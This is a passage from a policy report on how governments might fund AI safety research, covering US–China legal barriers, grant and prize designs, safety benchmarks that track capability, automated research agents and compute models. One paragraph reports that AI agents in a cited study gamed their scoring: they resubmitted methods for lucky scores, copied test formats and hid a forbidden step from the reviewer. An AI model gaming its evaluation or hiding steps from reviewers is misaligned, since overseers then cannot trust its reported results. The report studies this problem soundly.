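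US export controls generally don't cover research that scientists intend to publish, but they do cover advanced chips and some unpublished technical knowledge. Sharing such knowledge with a visiting Chinese researcher inside the United States counts as an export to China. The United States has also tightened limits on Chinese organisations renting advanced chips abroad. A foreign funder could therefore find it easier to give a Chinese team cash than computing time.

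Some Chinese institutions face additional limits. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's official AI safety network, has been on the US Entity List since March 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. The listing does not itself prohibit a prize payment, but many funders would probably avoid a listed organisation. A 2020 presidential proclamation also bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy.

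Official joint research has a narrow legal basis. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it in December 2024 for five years. According to the State Department, the renewed agreement covers only basic research and doesn't support the development of critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI. A joint project on the mathematics of learning might qualify, but a project to test advanced AI agents would be harder to defend, even if its purpose were safety.

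### What Chinese law allows

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, gives the police the main role in supervising them. A foreign foundation must either register an office or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Otherwise, it may not fund people or organisations to carry out activities in mainland China, and they may not accept its money for that purpose. Exchanges between universities and scientific institutes fall under separate rules, so a foreign university may have an easier route than a foundation.

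Chinese data rules restrict what a funded team can send back. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules, organisations need a government assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Rules from 2024 exempt data that comes from academic cooperation if it contains neither important data nor personal information. Test results from a public model should usually qualify for the exemption, but a laboratory may be unsure whether a log of successful attacks on a model used by a bank or a power company does.

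China's secrecy laws create similar uncertainty. Since May 2024 a revised law has required government bodies to protect "work secrets" as well as state secrets, and the counter-espionage law now covers documents and data related to "national security and interests". A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a Chinese system would have to consider these laws before reporting it to a foreign funder. A grant is less risky if the contract allows the researcher to withhold such findings, but the funder then learns less about the most serious flaws.

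### Could a team in China apply to the Alignment Project?

The published rules of Britain's Alignment Project do not exclude applicants in China. The AI Security Institute told applicants that researchers could be of any nationality and based in any country. A university qualifies if it can receive money from its own country's main research funder. Tsinghua University can receive grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, so it should meet this basic test.

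The AI Security Institute runs background checks on every applicant. It verifies legal registration, assesses the organisation's financial soundness, and uses Spotlight, a British government tool for checking grant applicants. International researchers must also pass checks against money laundering. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which the institute published, allows it and its partners to remove an application if the information doesn't satisfy them. The published rules don't specify how a university with military ties would be treated, so a Chinese applicant can't tell in advance how likely it is to pass.

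A Chinese team could also have trouble using the computing and model credits that come with some of the grants. Several of the project's partners are American companies subject to export rules, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China. The institute could fund a theoretical project with cash alone, but a team running large experiments would have to find computing elsewhere.

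### What investigations did to joint work

Even lawful cooperation can seem dangerous to the researchers involved. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in 2021. Only about a quarter included charges under the main law against economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed links to China rather than stolen technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

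The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran its own investigations of researchers with foreign ties. In 2023 it gave the magazine *Science* figures on 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. Most were Asian, and most of the links under investigation were with China. Some had broken disclosure rules, so the figures don't show how many cases were unjustified. But other scientists could see that a foreign grant might end a career even without a criminal trial.

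For *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. People with strong feelings about the investigations may have been more likely to answer, so the shares for the whole group could be lower.

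Publication records support this. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive relative to the others. The pandemic also disrupted work with China in those years, so the investigations may not explain the whole decline.

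The researchers an exchange most needs, those who know people in both countries, therefore have the most reason to stay away. A funder could reduce the risk by publishing its contracts, naming every source of money and telling winners what they may have to disclose, but it can't promise that a later government will treat the same link as harmless.

### Designs that remain

Four designs avoid at least some of these barriers.

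| Design | Who pays | Who judges | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel funding | Each government pays its own researchers | Both governments' agencies | Either government refuses a project or ends the programme |
| Fund in a third country | Several governments and private donors | An international panel | Members disagree over control, or a host withdraws |
| Private fellowship | A foundation | Reviewers chosen by the foundation | Visa rules, Chinese limits on foreign foundations, or loss of funding |
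| Prize open to all nationalities | A foundation or a government whose laws allow it | An independent jury | Legal limits on payment, or pressure on people not to enter |

#### Parallel funding

In a parallel programme, no money has to cross the border. In the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, which the two governments announced in 2009, each country's public money paid only for its own researchers. The plan was to spend $150 million over the first five years on cleaner coal, vehicles and buildings, with half from each country. Companies and universities contributed part of the total.

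Agreements on intellectual property made it easier for companies to take part. Each partner kept ownership of the technology it already had. Partners could use, in both countries, an invention from a jointly funded project even if only one side had made it, but they had to negotiate the terms. A safety programme could use simpler rules if it required teams to publish everything and kept companies' unreleased models out of the work.

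China already funds many joint research projects with other countries. NYU Shanghai's *2026 MOST National Key R&D Plan* (2026) summarises a call from the Chinese science ministry that opened in May 2026. The call lists AI among the subjects for joint work with Croatia, Belarus and the BRICS group of emerging economies, and for joint laboratories with European and Arab countries. The five planned projects with Croatia share 7.5 million yuan, about $210,000 each over two years. None of the listed subjects is AI safety, and there is no separate scheme for the United States or Britain.

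The Chinese applicant must sign an agreement with a foreign partner before applying and promise to spend at least six months a year on the project. Scientists with a doctorate can apply without a senior title, which makes the call more open to younger scientists than the Chinese grants for explainable AI, although they still need a foreign partner with funding.

Joint projects can be very hard to fund when each country's agency judges proposals separately. If each agency approves 20% of proposals and their decisions are unrelated, only 4% will win approval from both. The agencies can avoid this by appointing one joint panel, or by letting one agency judge the science while the other checks only eligibility and security. Either method requires each government to trust the other's experts to some extent.

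The United States and China could start with a narrow topic, such as comparing tests on a public model. Even that would need political approval, since their renewed science agreement gives little support for work on AI.

#### A fund in a third country

Researchers might find it easier to accept money from a neutral host than from a rival government. China Focus suggests Singapore as a meeting place because both sides accept it, and Singapore has already hosted the conference where participants agreed on safety priorities. A fund there is much harder to accept than a conference, because a government would want to know who owned the money and whether it could refuse a project.

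An AI fund could work like the Moscow centre, where every government had a say on every project but each chose where to put its own money. Singapore could pay a Chinese team and Britain an American one, while a single scientific panel ranked all the proposals. The panel should include Chinese and American researchers, and members should not judge proposals from their own institutions.

China would probably want its officials to approve proposals before the panel saw them, as Russia did. That would protect applicants from being accused of acting without the state's knowledge. It would also let officials reject embarrassing topics, such as ways to bypass political controls on a chatbot. The fund could publish the number of rejections by topic, without naming applicants, so that donors knew what officials had kept from the panel.

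A neutral host does not exempt the fund from American export controls. If the fund bought computing time in Singapore for a Chinese university, the limits on renting advanced chips could still apply. The fund could start with theory and small experiments, or run tests for all the teams and give everyone the results. Lawyers would have to check the second option too, because running a test for a Chinese team might count as providing it a service.

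Russia's exit is a reason to plan from the start for members to withdraw. In 2011 the Moscow centre still had 355 Russian projects under way, worth about $155 million. Its board later spent years trying to settle what would happen to equipment that had entered Russia free of tax and customs duty. An AI fund could require members to deposit the full cost of a project before it began and let existing projects finish after a member left.

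#### Private fellowships

A fellowship can support a researcher who studies in a country that both governments accept. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, offers *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* that cover tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the United States, Britain or Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. They fund work on relations between the two countries rather than technical research, but a technical version could use the same terms.

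The institute has named five fellows in the classes of 2025 and 2026. It will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders its fellowship programmes, including the technical ones, and has given no date for their return. A private donor can start or stop funding without a diplomatic agreement. Students need to see money set aside for the whole degree before they commit to a field with few jobs.

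A fellowship held abroad avoids most of China's restrictions on foreign foundations, because the foundation pays for study outside the mainland. However, the student still has to get a visa and may never return after graduating. Fellowships at Chinese universities would keep people closer to the field that needs to grow, but the foundation would need a legal way to fund them, perhaps through a foreign university with an existing partnership. The foundation could offer one or two years of support after a doctorate, when young researchers are most likely to leave safety research for a company job.

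#### A prize open to everyone

A recognition prize has fewer legal problems than a grant because it rewards work that is already public, so the funder doesn't direct research inside China or receive unpublished data. Paying the prize may fall outside China's ban on unregistered foundations funding activities, though the organisers would need legal advice, and permission for any events in China. China's income tax law exempts science prizes awarded by foreign and international organisations.

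The prize would suit a foundation or a government such as Singapore's, since American agencies could not pay Chinese winners under the 2010 prize law. A jury from several countries could choose papers or testing tools that other laboratories had already reproduced. Taking nominations from scientists would be safer than requiring applicants to submit private records, and candidates should be able to decline before any announcement.

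In China, the honour could matter more than the cash. A young researcher might spend a $30,000 prize within a year, but an award that a university counted toward promotion could support a whole career in safety. British machinery makers also seem to have valued medals more than prize money. Organisers would need Chinese scientists on the jury and the respect of Chinese universities from the start, because an award that Beijing saw as foreign propaganda could harm its winners.

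The American and Chinese governments could also sponsor the same prize without paying each other's scientists. One jury would rank all the entries, the United States would pay American winners, and China would pay Chinese ones. Joint teams would be harder to pay because the American eligibility rule applies to each member of a group. The organisers might have to give such a team the medal and find a private donor for the money.

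## Would more safety research bought this way make AI safer?

A government could use grants, prizes and exchanges well and still not make AI safer. The research might make AI systems more powerful, or developers might ignore it. AI agents might soon do the same work for much less money. Companies and governments might treat the subsidy as a reason to do less themselves.

### Safety research that raises capability

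Safety research can also make AI more capable, and this spillover matters to a funder. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes chatbots both less harmful and more useful. A government that had paid for the early work would have funded both a safety method and much of what made chatbots a commercial success.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable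 models tend to do worse on safety.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoids stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resists human-written attacks on its safeguards | HarmBench | −31.4% |
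| Does not just agree with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The average agreement between capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so the top three safety benchmarks in the table look much like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of AI safety benchmarks have this problem. A developer can raise its score on them by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They add that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

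These correlations show that more capable models do better on some safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. This matters mainly for deciding what to reward, because a prize for a high TruthfulQA score could go to whoever had the biggest model. There is also less reason to spend public money on a problem that shrinks as models improve than on one that grows, such as flattery or knowledge of weapons.

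Ren and colleagues' argument is weaker for scalable oversight. They found that two sets of exam questions that researchers use in oversight experiments correlated with capability at 78% and 89%, and concluded that the field largely repackages capability work. But an oversight experiment can test whether a weak judge reaches the right answer with help from a stronger system. A hard exam is reasonable to use in that test, even though the exam by itself measures capability.

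Later work suggests that such correlations are fragile. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe. Across 20 models, the benchmark's standard score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. For the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised, the correlation fell from 0.85 among the first nine models tested to 0.16 across the 20. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. A funder should therefore try a benchmark on many models, and on a few useless programs like this one, before announcing the rules of a prize that uses it.

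Safety benchmarks also agree less with one another than capability benchmarks do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently. Safety may have many parts, so this does not prove that the tests are bad, but a gain on one test is weak evidence of a gain on another.

The case for funding safety separately is that general progress in AI does not produce it. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more. Targeted work seems to help. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*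 (2026), training agents specifically for safety made them much less vulnerable than one would expect from greater capability alone.

Some spillover may also be worth accepting. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, the monthly risks of catastrophe add up to 1.39 over an 18-month period of rapid progress, and a one-month delay lowers that total by about 0.083. Adding 0.06 to the initial stock of safety knowledge would lower the total by about as much, and a laboratory's ordinary safety research produces that much knowledge in about three weeks. A project that brought advanced AI forward by a month would therefore still reduce the danger if it supplied more than three weeks' worth of safety knowledge. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they show why a funder should compare the size of the two effects rather than reject every project with some spillover. The funder can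 measure both effects by testing a model's safety and capability before and after applying a method to it.

### Will developers use the results?

Researchers outside the leading companies usually reach the most advanced models through an interface that lets them send questions and read answers. This access is enough for some useful work. Wang and colleagues, who list themselves as independent researchers, tested up to 22 models this way. But they warn that nobody can be sure of repeating the tests exactly, because a company can change the system behind the interface. Researchers also cannot use an interface to examine a network's internal processes, which much interpretability work requires.

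Outside researchers can study models that anyone can download, but these may not behave like the most advanced ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports experiments done mostly on downloadable models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, which many universities could afford. The researchers also tried their approach on an early, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, and an outside team could not have run that experiment without the company's agreement.

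Developers may not use even good results. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often they adopt safety methods from outside, so the evidence is scattered cases. Companies widely adopted human feedback, and it improved their products. The tools from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were public, but for months most people could not run them. Developers can also adopt a test and misuse it. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented results from one part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison.

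Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, a few jurisdictions were starting to require some risk-management practices by law, but most practices remained voluntary. Developers that are free to choose will prefer methods that cost little or improve the product, so they have the least reason to use the research that most needs public money.

Governments can reduce this problem before they award a grant. They could ask developers to name a safety standard a method would have to meet for them to adopt it, or buy AI services only from companies that use certain safeguards. A public safety institute with access to unreleased models could run outside teams' experiments and return the results without sharing the models. Researchers can help by developing methods that don't make models much less capable. Chen and colleagues, for example, rejected any method that significantly reduced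 a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

### When AI agents do the research

Grants and fellowships mostly pay for people's time, which may not stay the scarcest input in safety research. Chen and colleagues had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, flattery, invented claims and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed and tried training methods, and shared the results with one another.

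The agents aimed to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap they closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by focusing on the easiest one. They kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

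The best method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, for almost every fault, in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

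The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the agents were much cheaper. A full run cost at most $960, at about $4 an hour for each agent and not counting the chips for training models, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

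In the experiment on the unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for about 60 hours. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples. The audit covered the same ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, so the score does not show that the model was nearly as safe overall as the released version.

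The main limit is that people had already identified the faults and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended problems that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Experiments would also be slower and more expensive for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not work well beyond it, so several good tests were essential.

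The monitoring system also flagged the agents for cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. In others, they copied the format of a test or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but a more determined agent might hide it better.

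If agents take over this kind of work, people who can design tests and check results will become more valuable. A funder that spent the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $35 million) entirely on agents, at $8 an hour including chips, could run about 500 of them continuously for a year. At the pace of Chen's experiment, they would produce more than two million methods, and reading each one for ten minutes would take one person about 270 working years. The funder would have to rely on automated scoring to choose which ones people read.

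### Where would the computing power come from?

Gan's model of compute allocation does not include researchers. In it, a laboratory builds up safety knowledge with time and computing power. The laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator then chooses how much to move to safety, and whether to take it from customers or from capability research. The model limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18-month period, and limits the delay to any new capability to 12 months.

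Safety research learns faster with more computing power, but with diminishing returns:

learning speed = f + (1 − f) × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

Here f is the fraction of learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as lessons from watching models in use, and Gan sets it at one half. With that value, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8%, the most that customers can fund at a constant rate within the limit, speeds learning by 36%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to the 51% reported earlier if the laboratory does most of the extra safety work at the beginning.

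Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But it also delays better models and the date when customers can use the chips now used for capability research. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers costs less than taking it from capability research if customers will receive more than 63.5% of all computing power once the period ends. Below that share, taking it from capability research costs less.

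Gan tests how much this answer depends on the inputs. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the laboratory's computing power, taking a little of it causes so short a delay that less is lost than by taking the same amount from customers, whatever customers receive later. Anthropic's accounts suggest this could be the case now. At least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, although that figure includes safety work, internal use and free users. The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than estimates.

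For a public funder, f matters most. If 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, the same increase in safety's share speeds up learning by only 7%, and buying chips achieves little. Nobody seems to have measured f. The agents in Chen's study needed many training runs, which suggests computing power matters for work on well-defined faults. Developing new theories may depend much more on people.

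Existing grant programmes are also too small to pay for a change as large as the one in the model. If a laboratory spent $10 billion a year on computing, moving another 9.8% of that to safety would cost $980 million a year for that laboratory alone, about 28 times the Alignment Project's total funding.

A government with tens of millions to spend should therefore fund work that company laboratories are unlikely to do. It should start with public tests for neglected faults, because both human and automated researchers could use them. Grants for computing power should also cover salaries for engineers and for people who check the results. Part of the budget could pay to repeat promising experiments on larger models.

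Measuring how much safety research advances capability also deserves funding. Gan considers a regulator that must choose its rule before knowing how safety research works. In one case, the rule could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Learning whether safety research also advances capability would eliminate this added risk, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Gan assumes the information is free and perfect, so real measurements would be worth less.

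### Duties on developers

Public funding could relieve developers of some responsibility for safety. If a government pays for a test that a company would have developed itself, the company can spend the savings on more powerful models. A minister who has just announced a safety programme may also feel less pressure to regulate. There is little direct evidence on how often either happens. Governments can still make developers responsible for safety in other ways.

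| Measure | What it requires | Main weakness | What public money can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding duty | Developers spend a set share of their budget or computing power on safety | They can relabel product work | Outside researchers who check what counts |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm they cause | They cannot pay for a catastrophe, and cause may be hard to prove | Methods for tracing a failure to its source |
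| Licensing | Developers pass tests before they release a model | It depends on reliable tests | Better tests and people to run them |

A legal duty to fund safety research would raise far more money than grants do, and it would be harder to abandon than a voluntary promise such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power. If companies spend the money themselves, their researchers have access to the best models but little independence. Researchers paid from an outside fund would be independent but may lack that access, so the law would also have to require companies to provide it.

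Liability works better for frequent, modest accidents than for rare disasters. A company with $50 billion in assets cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it only a small part of the incentive it should have to prevent that damage. Licensing can stop a release before anyone is harmed, but the regulator has to know what to test. Public research on tests would help with that, and companies would have a reason to use the research if they needed a licence.

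In Tsoy's model of everyday AI errors, a minimum safety standard makes companies invest more in safety. A strict standard also lowers their profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider of the underlying model out of the market. Governments could reduce compliance costs by paying once for methods that every company can use. Public funding adds little when the law already requires a company to develop a method and the company can afford to do so.

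These measures do not necessarily slow development. In Gan's racing model, requiring every laboratory to put 25% of its computing power into safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a common rule on the pace of capability research cuts it to 4.1%. The size of the difference depends on the scenario, but a safety requirement does not change each laboratory's reward for arriving first.

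### When a subsidy slows the race, and when it speeds it up

A subsidy can change how fast developers move as well as how much they spend on safety. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models two teams that choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost c, and a team that skips them moves s times as fast. The teams share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. Comparing the payoffs shows how large a reward for taking precautions must be to make up for going slower:

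reward needed = c + b × (s − 1) ÷ (2 × (s + 1))

Suppose b is $12 million, c is $1 million and skipping precautions doubles a team's speed. The reward must then exceed $3 million a round to make precautions the more profitable choice, whatever the other team does. A $1 million government payment would cover the full cost of the precautions, but the team would still lose $2 million by going slower, so it would still skip them. A $4 million payment would make precautions more profitable and slow the race. The calculation covers one round and leaves out the prize for finishing first and the risk of disaster.

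Cheaper computing power for every developer has a different effect, because developers can use it for speed as well as safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between the two. In simplified form,

performance = (computing power for performance)^β

safety = (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

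Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so odds of 4 mean an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponent α describes how quickly extra computing power improves safety, β describes how quickly it improves performance, and θ describes how much harder better performance makes it to keep a system safe. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance, its odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ).

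With α and β both at 0.5, the result depends on θ. When θ is 0.5, doubling raises an 80% chance of avoiding disaster to about 83%. When θ is 1, the chance stays the same, and when θ is 1.5, it falls to about 77%. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose their own spending. Cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI, so a general computing subsidy could make a disaster more or less likely, even if its supporters call it a safety measure. Credits that researchers can use only for safety experiments carry less of this risk if someone checks how they are used.

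A government could also subsidise just one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy puts that developer so far ahead that it can stop worrying about its rivals and use its cheap computing power for safety. But this would create a dominant company, and a smaller subsidy can increase the danger by intensifying the race. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually reduces the danger, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often increases it.
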